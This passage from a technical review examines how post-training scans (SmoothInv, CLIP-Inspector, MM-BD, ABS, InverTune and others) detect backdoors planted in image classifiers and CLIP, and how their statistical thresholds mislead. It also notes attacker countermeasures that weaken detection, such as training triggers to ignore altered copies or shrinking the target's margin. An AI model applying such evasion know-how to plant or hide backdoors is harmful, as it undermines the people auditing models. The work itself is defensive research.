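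BAN also criticizes BTI-DBF for relying too heavily on backdoor features being easy to tell from benign ones. The attack on FeatureRE shows that an attacker can make these features harder to tell apart during training, with some loss of accuracy.

### SmoothInv: one image and a fixed budget

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and compares perturbation sizes across classes. SmoothInv, introduced by Sun and Kolter (2023) in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, instead sets the same maximum perturbation size for every class and compares success rates.

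The search starts from a single clean image $x$ and adds a perturbation $p$. There is no mask. Instead of the model's own output, SmoothInv uses the average over $N$ noisy copies of the image,

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $f$ here returns the probability of every class. It then maximises the probability that $G(x+p)$ gives to the candidate class, keeping the length $\|p\|_2$ below a fixed budget of 5 or 10. Sun and Kolter used 40 noisy copies and 400 steps.

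The averaging matters because even an ordinary network can be fooled by a perturbation with no recognisable pattern. Adding random noise usually destroys the effect of such a perturbation, but a planted trigger can survive it. In one model with a nine-pixel trigger, moderate noise reduced accuracy on clean images from 69% to 3%, yet the trigger still worked 95% of the time. At that noise level the model responded to the trigger and almost nothing else, so following its gradients led to the trigger.

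SmoothInv identifies the target class by adding each class's perturbation to other clean images. A perturbation for a clean class can exploit details of the one image it came from, so it barely works on others. For the target class, the search tends to reproduce something like the trigger, which also works on other images.

Sun and Kolter tested this on four backdoored models, and the target class stood out in each. The perturbations for that class worked on 88% to 99.5% of images, while Neural Cleanse, given the same single image, never exceeded 16%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because one of the models had only two classes and no clean models were tested, which leaves the false positive rate unknown. The method also needs a starting image on which the trigger works. For a one-to-one backdoor, that image must come from the source class, which the defender doesn't know.

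Sun and Kolter say that SmoothInv, too, does not apply to warps and filters. The reason is probably that a perturbation of limited length suits only patches. The test on other images doesn't depend on patches, though, and CLIP-Inspector uses a similar test with a different family of triggers.

### CLIP-Inspector: a faint perturbation on unrelated pictures

CLIP is a model that compares images with text. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle". CLIP predicts the class whose phrase best matches the image. To save computation when adapting CLIP to a new task, a company can leave both encoders unchanged and train only a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each image. This is one form of prompt tuning.

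A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in that small network. In the BadCLIP attack, an invisible perturbation barely changes the image's features, but it changes the prompt enough to make the target class match best. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that this defeats methods like FeatureRE and UNICORN, which rely on the backdoor showing up in the image features.

Their scan, published in April 2026, gives each candidate class $c$ one perturbation $\delta$ for all images and minimises

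$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\ne c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big] \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

The score $l_c$ measures how well the image matches class $c$, so the bracket is the logit margin, the candidate's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The bound allows every pixel to change, but no colour value may change by more than 4 steps out of 255. $D$ contains 1,000 unlabelled pictures from a public collection, so the defender doesn't need the customer's data. None of the pictures belongs to any candidate class, so if they start being classified as $c$, it can't be because they already showed that class.

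The search passes through the pictures once, in 32 steps. On BadCLIP models, the resulting perturbation worked 91% of the time for the target class and about 5% of the time for other classes. With cross-entropy in place of the margin, the rate for the target class was 81%. Here the success rate separates the target class from the others because the budget is too tight for most clean classes.

Jindal and colleagues score each class using its perturbation's success rate on held-out pictures and the average loss during the search. They standardise both measures across the classes and subtract the loss from the success rate, so a class scores highly if its perturbation worked well and was easy to find. They then standardise the result again and flag the model if any class scores 2 or more. If the scores in clean models were normally distributed, the highest of 50 would pass 2 about two times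 in three. The scan flagged only one of ten clean models, so real scores evidently aren't normally distributed, and 2 may be a poor threshold for other kinds of model.

The test used ten image datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones trained on each, making 50 models. The triggers were BadCLIP's perturbation, a visible blend, a sparse, faint pattern called SIBA, and a warp. The test compared the scan with Neural Cleanse and with Tao's method, which counts changed pixels. The table shows how many of the ten targets each method found for each attack, with the number of wrong labels in brackets.

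| Trigger | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Tao's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 9 (0) | 1 (30) | 6 (11) |
| Blend | 10 (1) | 2 (24) | 10 (8) |
| SIBA | 10 (0) | 0 (32) | 6 (15) |
| Warp | 8 (1) | 1 (35) | 2 (11) |

CLIP-Inspector identified 37 of the 40 target classes and correctly classified 47 of the 50 models as clean or backdoored. It scored a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one about 97% of the time. For Neural Cleanse, the figure was 50%, no better than chance, because it found successful triggers for both clean and backdoored classes, and the trigger sizes didn't reliably distinguish them.

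In one of the 47 right verdicts, the scan flagged the wrong class. It missed the target in two models trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but Jindal and colleagues list only one as a failure. They count the other, which has a warp trigger, as a success because the scan still flagged a class, though not the target. All three wrong verdicts came from datasets that the models classified poorly.

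The search was also easier than a real one because the scan considered at most 50 classes per model, and Jindal and colleagues always included the true target among them. A 50-class scan took less than an hour on one processor, so checking 1,000 classes might take most of a day. Each extra class also adds another chance of picking the wrong target.

CLIP-Inspector found 18 of the 20 targets for blends and warps, although neither trigger belongs to the family it searches. The blend changed colours by at least 40 steps, ten times the budget, and no fixed perturbation can reproduce a warp. The scan found these targets using a substitute for the attacker's trigger, as Neural Cleanse did for the two Trojan models it scanned.

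An attacker can try to remove these substitutes. Jindal and colleagues trained a version of BadCLIP to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered copies. The scan still found the target in 8 of 10 models, while the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%. According to Reese and colleagues, a related project called GRASP found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered images. This gradual change lets a gradient search move toward the trigger, and making the backdoor more exact makes that harder.

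Their repair experiment shows the importance of identifying the right class. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures with the target class's perturbation reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%. Using a perturbation made for a wrong class reduced it only to 47.0%, slightly lower than the 52.7% with random noise.

### The price of a wider family

The best trigger in a larger family is at least as good as the best one in any smaller family it contains, for clean classes as well as the target. Allowing warps, filters and image-dependent changes therefore lets a scan find more real triggers, but also gives it more ways to push images into a class that nobody attacked. FeatureRE and UNICORN add constraints to try to give the target class most of the benefit of the larger search.

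Searching the wider family of triggers did not improve detection of ordinary patches in the *UNICORN* test. K-Arm, which uses a plain pixel mask, detected all 20 patch backdoors and flagged none of the 20 clean models. UNICORN detected 19 and flagged one clean model, but a difference of one model on each count could easily be luck.

Wang, Mei and colleagues showed the trade-off more directly by varying FeatureRE's limits on 20 backdoored models with image-dependent triggers and 20 clean ones. With the usual limit of 0.15 on how far the altered image may stray from the original, the method detected 19 backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean model. Tightening the limit to 0.05 eliminated the false positive but reduced detections to 18, while loosening it to 0.35 detected all 20 backdoors but wrongly flagged three clean models. They could compare these settings because they knew which models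 had backdoors, but a defender with a single suspect model has to choose the limit in advance.

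## Can the target class be found without reconstructing the trigger?

Anyone who searches for a trigger has to choose a family of triggers, and limits on it, before knowing what the attacker planted. Some methods avoid that choice by looking for other signs of a backdoor: how far the model's score for one class can rise above the rest, whether its neurons or weights favour one class, and which class its wrong answers fall into. Several of them still reconstruct a trigger after finding a candidate class, to confirm a suspicion or repair the model.

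### The largest margin

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for every class, called the logit. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues measure how far ahead of all the others each class's logit can get on any image whatever. For each class $c$ they compute

$$r_c = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Big[\, g_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} g_k(x) \Big],$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ and $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible image, including those that look like nothing at all. The part in brackets is the same margin that CLIP-Inspector uses, but CLIP-Inspector measures it on real photographs and may change them only faintly.

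The search starts from an image of random pixels and changes it step by step to increase the margin, keeping every pixel within its valid range. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so Wang and colleagues repeat it from 30 random images and keep the largest margin. They do this for every class, then test whether the largest of these margins is an outlier. If it is, they identify its class as the target.

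MM-BD needs no clean images because it only searches for an image with a high margin, whereas Neural Cleanse needs images from other classes to check that a trigger redirects them to the target class. MM-BD also uses the same formula whether the attacker used a patch, a blend or a warp. Its search requires gradients, so a defender who can only submit images and read the labels would need something like Model X-ray instead.

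Wang and colleagues expect the target class to reach a larger margin because the network overfits to the trigger. The ordinary features of a class vary a lot. Birds, for example, come in many species, and photos show them from different angles and in different light. The trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image, and it has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Training on so many copies of it leads to overfitting, which raises the target's logit unusually high and pushes the other logits down, widening the margin.

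They also give a short derivation for a linear model, in which $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. Suppose that after training, every training image has a margin of at least $\tau$. Take a clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$ and its stamped copy $x_s + v$, which the attacker labelled $t$. Then

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x_s + v) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad (w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau,$$

and adding the two gives

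$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead of $\tau$ and then give the target a lead of $\tau$. The trigger by itself therefore puts the target at least $2\tau$ ahead of the source class, twice the lead that training guarantees for an ordinary image.

This derivation proves less than it seems to, because the same addition shows that the difference between two clean images, $x_a - x_b$, from classes $a$ and $b$, also puts $a$ at least $2\tau$ ahead of $b$. A trigger differs in that it achieves this with a small change. In a linear model, tripling the strength of a pattern triples its effect, and a faint pattern can be strengthened a lot before the pixels reach their limits. The derivation is therefore most convincing for faint triggers, and the case for other triggers rests on experiments.

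In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network to sort points on a plane into three classes, with 500 training points per class, and planted a backdoor using either 10 or 100 extra points. In both cases the target class had an abnormally large maximum margin, and the class stood out more with 100 extra points.

The main test used 520 backdoored image classifiers and 100 clean ones. The triggers were a faint chessboard over the whole image, a single altered pixel, two kinds of patch, and a blended patch of noise. A detection counted only if the method identified the correct target class. The table shows how many target classes each method identified, with the number of clean models it wrongly flagged as backdoored in brackets. The ABS method examines individual neurons.

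| Dataset | Backdoored models | Clean models | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 30 | 274 (4) | 206 (13) | 202 (2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 30 | 87 (0) | 67 (14) | 59 (1) |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 10 | 9 (0) | 8 (7) | 2 (1) |
| Traffic signs | 120 | 30 | 108 (3) | 72 (10) | 67 (5) |

MM-BD identified 92% of the target classes and wrongly flagged 7 of the 100 clean models as backdoored, while Neural Cleanse identified 68% and wrongly flagged 44. Neural Cleanse was at a disadvantage because it had only ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets. But the choice of thresholds favored the rival methods, because Wang and colleagues set those methods' thresholds to give their best results and kept MM-BD's fixed.

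MM-BD did less well when the trigger worked on only one source class. On CIFAR-10 it identified the target in 127 of 150 such attacks, compared with 147 of 150 when all the other classes were sources. It still did better on the single-source attacks than Neural Cleanse (103) and ABS (88). A mask scan has to find one trigger that moves images from every class to the target, and a backdoor with only one source class may not have such a trigger.

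MM-BD depends on the network having learned the trigger thoroughly. Wang and colleagues tested this with clean-label attacks of varying strength. MM-BD found 1 of 10 backdoors when the trigger worked 11% of the time, 6 at 65%, 8 at 88% and all 10 at 94%. This weakness matters little if an attacker wants a reliable trigger. MM-BD also found all 10 backdoors with warp triggers and 8 of 10 with triggers that differed from image to image. The latter have no single pattern of pixels to memorise, but Wang and colleagues explain that they still look alike inside the network.

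Clean classes can overfit too. If the pictures of a class are nearly uniform, its intrinsic features repeat as a trigger does, and the class may reach a large margin without any attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a badly unbalanced training set can have a similar effect. A later variant of MM-BD suppresses the intrinsic features before measuring the margin. An attacker who controls training can also fine-tune the model to shrink the target's maximum margin while keeping the backdoor. Wang and colleagues say this is slow because every attempt to shrink the margin requires a new search for the image that maximises it.

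### Neurons and weights

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation, 2019) searches individual neurons for the source of a large margin at the output. It runs a clean image through the network, raises the value of one neuron while leaving the others in its layer unchanged, and records how the output changes. Raising an ordinary neuron may change the class of some images but not others. If raising a neuron produces the same class whatever the image shows, that neuron may belong to a backdoor, and the class becomes a candidate target.

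The neuron test saves work, but ABS still has to reconstruct a trigger before it flags a model as backdoored. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a way to shorten the list of possible targets. ABS then looks for a small patch that sends every image of some other class to the candidate, and flags the model if it finds one.

This makes the result depend on how large a patch ABS is allowed to use. Liu and colleagues examined the second round of the TrojAI competition, in which the polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS was allowed patches of 3,200 pixels, as it must be to catch the largest triggers, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models as backdoored. With smaller limits it flagged far fewer. Its false positive rate in the *MM-BD* test, 9 of 100 clean models, therefore doesn't carry over to settings where the defender has to allow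 for large triggers.

The neuron test can also fail to put the target on the list. In the *MM-BD* experiments on CIFAR-10, ABS found 28 of 60 backdoors with the chessboard trigger, while the margin search found 53. Wang and colleagues report that the chessboard raises activations inside the network only slightly above those of clean images. The backdoor probably works through many neurons that each contribute a little. Raising one of them would then reveal little, but the margin search uses the logits, which add up all their contributions.

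Vision transformers give another reason to doubt that a single neuron will represent the backdoor. These networks cut an image into square patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, which every layer reads and updates. An extra list collects information about the whole image, and the final layer uses it to choose the class. A feature in these networks is often a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that represents the trigger by running pairs of clean and stamped images through each model and averaging the difference in its internal activations.

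They then altered the weights so that the network could no longer write anything along that direction. Across 33 models whose triggers had worked at least 90% of the time, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. Most of the backdoor's effect evidently depends on a single direction. But calculating that direction requires stamped images, and a defender who had those could find the target class by checking how the model classifies them.

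Karayalçin and colleagues therefore also tried to identify the target class from the weights alone, reasoning that a backdoor may create a shortcut from the early layers straight to one class. In the final layer, each class $i$ has a row of weights $c_i$, which determines the direction that raises its logit. They compare this direction with the output weights $W$ of the first few layers, and compute the class's score from the entries of $|c_i^\top W|$ that exceed a threshold. They treat the top class as an outlier if its lead over the runner-up is more than three times the standard deviation of the other classes' scores.

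This takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It easily identified the target for two faint triggers, the warp used by an attack called WaNet and the reduced colour depth used by one called BPP. It was often borderline for SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, and it failed completely for patch triggers. The difference is probably because faint triggers that cover the whole image leave traces in every part of it, so the network can detect them early. Every model in the study had a backdoor, so the false positive rate is unknown. Whether the score works also depends on the threshold and the number of layers, which a defender would have to choose without knowing the target class.

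### Where wrong answers land

If a backdoor makes images of every class easy to misclassify as the target class, the model might sometimes make that mistake even without the trigger. The simplest test is to check whether one class receives too many of the model's errors on clean photographs. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this while developing Neural Cleanse, and it failed on their traffic-sign model. That isn't surprising, because ordinary mistakes mostly reflect which signs look alike, and a photograph without a trigger usually contains nothing that would activate the backdoor.

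The defender can get many more mistakes to count by using adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, so the search tends to end at the wrong class that is easiest to reach. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that in backdoored models this is often the target class.

Karayalçin and colleagues checked whether the same holds for vision transformers. They attacked clean images in five steps, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255, and counted how many of 3,200 results landed in the target class. These are the shares for models trained with 10% poisoned images:

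| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| Patch (TrojanNN) | 17.8% | 0.7% |
| Blend | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Hidden pattern (SSBA) | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 37.6% | 4.0% |
| Reduced colours (BPP) | 20.5% | 41.5% |

If adversarial examples were spread evenly across classes, each class would receive 10% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The target class receives more than that for every trigger on CIFAR-10, but only BPP gives a clear signal on CIFAR-100. The BadNets and WaNet targets also receive more than 1%, but Karayalçin and colleagues report that other classes in those models receive about as much. The other three targets receive less than 1%. So with a hundred classes, the class that receives the most adversarial examples is often not the target.

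The CIFAR-10 column may also overstate the signal. The study has no clean models for comparison, and the target is the same class in every model. That class's share is nearly the same for both patches and the blend, between 17.8% and 19.6%. The same pattern would appear if adversarial examples favoured that class regardless of the backdoor. Testing a clean model with the same architecture would show whether they do.

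The models' activations provide better evidence. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the change each adversarial example caused in the network's activations and the direction they had found for the trigger. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the sixth layer of the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoned images, adversarial examples that were classified as WaNet's target class had an average similarity of 0.68 to the trigger's direction, and those classified as other classes averaged −0.12. For BPP, the averages were 0.77 and 0.32. For the BadNets patch, they were 0.03 and 0.04, so the examples that reached its target class did not do so by changing the activations the way the trigger does.

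A perturbation of 8 steps out of 255 can resemble a slight warp or a small loss of colour depth, but it can't produce a bright square. The defender is therefore still assuming a family of changes, as in a trigger search. Even for faint triggers, the signal can be erratic. With SSBA, for example, the target class received almost nothing on CIFAR-100 but 69.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

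### One perturbation for every image

A perturbation made for a single image can exploit that image's quirks. A universal adversarial perturbation has to fool the model on all images, as a trigger does, so it should be more likely to use the backdoor. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a universal perturbation to find the target class in CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it with phrases.

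CLIP has no fixed list of classes. A defender can supply a list, such as the 1,000 class names of the ImageNet collection, but searching for a trigger for every name would be expensive. Sun and colleagues search once, for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify clean images, without specifying which class it should give instead. They then compare the model's answers before and after adding the perturbation and name the class

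$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(P_{\mathrm{adv}}(y) - P_{\mathrm{clean}}(y)\big),$$

where $P_{\mathrm{clean}}(y)$ is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class $y$, and $P_{\mathrm{adv}}(y)$ is the share after the perturbation. Subtracting the clean share prevents a class from winning merely because the model predicts it often anyway.

In a model whose target was "mushroom", the perturbation raised the share of images classified as mushrooms by 97.23 percentage points. The only other noticeable rise was 2.13 points for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The perturbation identified the target clearly, but it did not reproduce the trigger. Sun and colleagues found that the image encoder's features for perturbed images and for triggered images formed separate groups. They conclude that the backdoor makes the area around the target class generally easier to reach, so a perturbation can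 reach it without producing the same features as the trigger.

A perturbation that identifies the target class is therefore not necessarily useful for repairing the model. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned directly against the perturbation, the attack success rate still averaged 53.21% over six attacks. When they used it only to identify the class, then reconstructed a trigger for that class and fine-tuned against the trigger, the average fell well below 1%.

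The rule always returns some class, so to tell a backdoored model from a clean one, the defender would also need to know how large a rise to expect without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that adversarial examples in clean models spread roughly evenly over the classes, but this doesn't necessarily hold for a universal perturbation. If the same patch is pasted onto every photograph, CLIP might recognize it as a particular object and give every photograph the same wrong label.

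### What a wrong name costs

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested what happens when InverTune's perturbation and the attacker's trigger are of different kinds. They have a competing repair method to promote, but the test is well controlled. They used an attack called BadCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on poisoned pairs of images and captions. (It shares only its name with the attack in the *CLIP-Inspector* experiments, which leaves the image encoder alone.)

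In Wang and colleagues' first test, the target class was "banana" and the trigger was a small patch. InverTune also uses a patch as its perturbation, and that patch sent 76.34% of the test photographs to "banana", so InverTune identified the correct class. Wang and colleagues then replaced the trigger with a perturbation spread over the whole image, keeping the target and the rest of the set-up the same. The new trigger worked on 93.77% of images, but InverTune's patch sent 72.95% of the photographs to "screen" and hardly any to "banana", so InverTune identified the wrong class.

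A defender could not have noticed the error from the strength of the signal, because 72.95% is almost as convincing as 76.34%. The result also shows how strongly a universal patch can pull images toward a class that is not the target.

Wang and colleagues then ran InverTune's repair on the second model twice, changing only the name of the target. With the wrong name, "screen", the attack success rate after repair was 72.62%. With the correct name, "banana", it was 3.45%. Clean accuracy was 54.59% both times, so testing the repaired models on ordinary photographs would not have shown which repair had failed. The *CLIP-Inspector* repair experiment had a similar result.

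These figures come from a single model, but the same failure occurred with another attack, BadVision, which also spreads its trigger over the whole image. The target was "mushroom", but InverTune picked "maraca", whose share of the answers rose from 0.126% to 8.680%. The share for "mushroom" rose only from 0.296% to 1.012%, the ninth-largest rise. After the repair, the trigger still worked on 55.70% of images. A careful defender might have been suspicious in this case, since 8.680% is far from the near-total shift that InverTune produces when it works.

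A perturbation need not match the trigger closely to expose the target. In a separate test on 256 photographs, Wang and colleagues looked for perturbations that changed the image encoder's output as much as possible, without aiming at any class. They tried a patch in the centre of the image and a faint change to the whole image, and ranked ImageNet's 1,000 classes by how much the model's probability for each one rose. BadCLIP's trigger was a patch in the bottom right corner, a quarter the area of theirs, but its target still ranked first with the central patch, and 147th with the faint change. For BadVision, the target ranked first with the faint change and 218th with the patch.

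A defender could run both searches, but each ranks some class first, and in these two models the top-ranked classes differ. The defender can't easily choose between them by the size of the rise in probability. The search that suited the trigger raised the target's probability by 30.61 points for BadVision but by only 3.43 points for BadCLIP, so a cut-off strict enough to exclude weak signals could also exclude a real target.

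## How far must a class stand out before it is named?

All these scans give every class a score. In forced-choice identification, the defender names the top-ranked class, however small its lead.

A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor must also decide whether its top class is extreme enough to call the model backdoored. The threshold for that decision determines how many clean models the scan wrongly flags. Usually nobody knows that number in advance, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes as a general problem with anomaly detectors.

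A scan can rank the classes well and still flag wrong ones, as Neural Cleanse did with 23 labels in the YouTube Face model. MM-BD avoids these extra labels by naming only the top class when a model fails the test. This does not reduce false alarms on clean models, because a clean model is flagged whenever its top class passes the threshold.

### What an anomaly index of 2 lets through

Wang and colleagues don't calculate how often Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2 would flag a class in a clean model, but the normal distribution gives a rough answer. Suppose the trigger sizes of clean classes are independent draws from one normal distribution, and the median and the MAD capture its centre and spread exactly. Any one class then falls more than two standard deviations below the centre with probability 0.0228. The chance that at least one of $K$ classes does so is

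$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^K.$$

The last column of the table shows how high the threshold would have to be to keep that chance at 5%.

| Classes | Expected flags in a clean model | Chance of at least one flag | Index needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 1.0 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 90% | 3.28 |
| 1,283 | 29 | nearly 100% | 3.94 |

So the claim that a class with an index above 2 has a 95% probability of being an outlier is reasonable only if the defender picked that class before the scan. It doesn't hold for the class with the smallest of 43 triggers, let alone the smallest of 1,283. With the stricter thresholds, a defender would still catch the target in the sample traffic-sign model, whose index was 3.65, but would narrowly miss the YouTube Face target, whose index was 3.91.

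For YouTube Face, the calculation predicts 29 flags, give or take about 5, so chance alone could explain the 23 wrong labels in the backdoored model.

The clean YouTube Face model had no flags. Under the same assumptions, the probability of that is less than one in a trillion, so at least one assumption must be badly wrong for that model.

Normality is the likelier culprit. A trigger's size can't be negative but can be very large, so the sizes may bunch up on the low side and trail off on the high side. Fewer clean classes then fall far below the median than a normal distribution predicts. This protects clean models, but it can also hide a target, because even a trigger of size zero only has an index of

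$$\frac{M}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

In the sample traffic-sign model this ceiling is 64.47 divided by 13.24, or 4.87. If the sizes followed an exponential distribution, which is much more lopsided, the ceiling would be 0.97 and the rule could never flag anything.

Dependence between classes has a limited effect on false flags. If something about the network makes every class easier to reach, the median falls too and the indices hardly change. Similar classes may still have correlated indices, such as the German benchmark's several speed-limit signs that differ only in the number. Flags would then be concentrated in fewer clean models, but the expected number per model would stay the same. The clean YouTube Face model would have at least a 5% chance of no flags only if its 1,283 classes behaved like 130 or fewer independent ones.

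### A p-value for the most extreme class

The alternative is to build the number of classes into the test. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues set aside the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, and fit a distribution to the other $K-1$. This is the null distribution, their estimate of how the margins of clean classes vary. They use a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long upper tail. If $G(r)$ is the probability that a clean class's margin stays below $r$, then

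$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The power $G(r_{\max})^{K-1}$ is the probability that $K-1$ independent clean classes all stay below $r_{\max}$, so $p$ is the probability that at least one reaches it by chance. If $p$ is below 0.05, they report a backdoor and name the class with the largest margin. With 10 classes, this requires $G(r_{\max})$ to exceed $0.95^{1/9}$, which is 0.9943. With 43 classes it must exceed $0.95^{1/42}$, or 0.9988. A class therefore has to stand out more when it has more competitors. (Strictly, any of the $K$ classes in a clean model could come out on top, so the exponent should be $K$. With ten classes, that would only change the false accusation rate from 5% to 5.5%.)

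Xiang and colleagues designed the test for pairs of classes. For each pair, they take one divided by the size of the smallest perturbation that moves the source to the target, so suspicious pairs have large values. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so the exponent becomes 90. A single target can produce up to nine suspicious pairs, one for each source class, so they leave out the nine largest values when they fit the null distribution.

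Leaving them out makes the test much more sensitive. Xiang and colleagues tested 25 CIFAR-10 models with each of three attacks and caught 23, 23 and 25 of them. When they fitted the null distribution to all 90 values instead, they caught only 12, 11 and 13, because the backdoor had widened the distribution that was supposed to describe clean pairs.

But in a clean model, the nine omitted values are ordinary ones that happen to be the largest, so a curve fitted to the remaining 81 as if they were the whole set would be too narrow. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit the 81 as a distribution cut off at the smallest omitted value, then extend the curve past the cut.

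*MM-BD* doesn't mention this correction, which could matter a lot when there are few classes. Suppose the clean statistics follow an exponential distribution, and the defender estimates its mean from every class except the one with the largest statistic, with no correction. At a nominal false accusation rate of 5%, the defender would then accuse 17% of clean ten-class models and about 8% of clean 43-class models.

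Wang and colleagues did measure too many false accusations on CIFAR-10, and they tried stricter thresholds:

| Threshold for $p$ | Clean models accused | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

They blame the small number of classes, which leaves only nine margins for estimating the null. From those nine, the test has to estimate the level that only one clean class in 176 would exceed. With 43 classes, it has 42 margins and has to estimate the level that one in 819 would exceed. More classes give a better estimate of the curve's general shape, but the verdict always depends on a part of the tail where there are no data, and therefore on the family of curves the defender chose.

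A test can also produce fewer false positives than its threshold implies. Xiang and colleagues raised their threshold to 0.2, which should have produced about five false positives among 25 clean models, but five versions of their method each produced between zero and two. The values for clean pairs had a shorter tail than the gamma distribution, so the p-values were too high.

The Rayan AI Contest winners took a more pragmatic approach in *No Trust Issues Here* (2025). They measured the highest confidence the model could reach for each class and tried every distribution in a standard statistics package as the null. They kept the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones, and flagged a model as backdoored if its top class had a p-value below 0.08. This may work well on models like those in the contest, but 0.08 isn't the share of clean models that would be flagged.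 If each class in a clean ten-class model independently had an 8% chance of falling below the threshold, 57% of such models would be flagged.

### When the other classes are a poor yardstick

Both tests compare each class with the others in the same model, so they need enough other classes. With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes, so two sizes that are close together by chance make the third look extreme. If the three sizes are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the rule flags the smallest a quarter of the time. The formula that assumes the spread is known exactly, applied to normally distributed sizes, gives only 7%. The 21% for ten classes is probably too low for the same reason.

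With only two classes, the anomaly index cannot single out either one. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both classes are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. Both indices are $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, whether the sizes are 60 and 61 or 2 and 500. The order-statistic test does not work either, because it would have to fit a distribution to a single number.

Having several target classes distorts the comparison even when the model has many classes. In Neural Cleanse, the extra targets shift the median and increase the MAD. The MM-BD test excludes only one class when it fits the null distribution, so a second target is included in the fit. Suppose the clean margins in a ten-class model average 2, one target has a margin of 20, and the defender fits an exponential distribution. The p-value is then 0.0004. If a second class also has a margin of 20, the mean of the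 nine fitted values doubles to 4, the p-value rises to 0.059, and the model passes.

In an all-to-all attack there are no clean classes left for comparison. Wang and colleagues planted ten such backdoors in CIFAR-10 models and compared the margins with those from ten clean models. The two groups hardly overlapped. Thresholds that flagged between 0% and 25% of clean classes caught about 99% of the target classes on average. So the margins still reveal the backdoor, but only when there are clean models for comparison. Even then, the comparison can produce false positives. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which concerns language models, two clean models trained at a lower learning rate exceeded a threshold set from other clean models.

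Clean classes may also differ from one another for ordinary reasons. If a model already mistakes some cats for dogs, it takes a smaller perturbation to turn most cats into dogs. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues plot the share of misclassified images against the size of the perturbation during the search. They fit a curve to estimate the perturbation size that would account for the initial mistakes, and add it to the final size for that pair of classes. The correction had little effect on their results, and they point out that two classes can be very similar without the model often confusing them.

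A very small p-value doesn't rule out an innocent cause either, because it measures only how badly the top class fits in with the rest. Wang and colleagues trained a clean CIFAR-10 model with an extra term that rewarded a large margin for trucks. It classified 91.42% of test images correctly, but its p-value was $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$. A model with a real backdoor, trained on equal numbers of images per class, had a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$. They say an honest supplier would have no reason to add such a term. But training on far more images of one class than of the others also caused false accusations.

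### Judging a class without the others

Two-class models are common. A medical classifier, for example, may only have to detect whether a disease is present. The defender of such a model needs a score that can be interpreted on its own. Trigger size is unsuitable because it depends on the task. A mask on a 96 by 96 pixel image is usually larger than one on a 32 by 32 pixel image, with or without a backdoor.

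*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, replaces perturbation size with a probability called expected transferability (ET). The defender takes a clean image from one class and finds the smallest perturbation that makes the model assign it to the other class. The defender then adds this perturbation to a second image from the same original class. If the second image also changes class, the perturbation transfers. ET is the probability that the perturbation transfers when both images are chosen at random from that class.

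In a backdoored model, the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted class may be close to the trigger, which also works on other images, so ET should be high. In a clean model, a perturbation just large enough to push one image across the decision boundary will usually fail on another.

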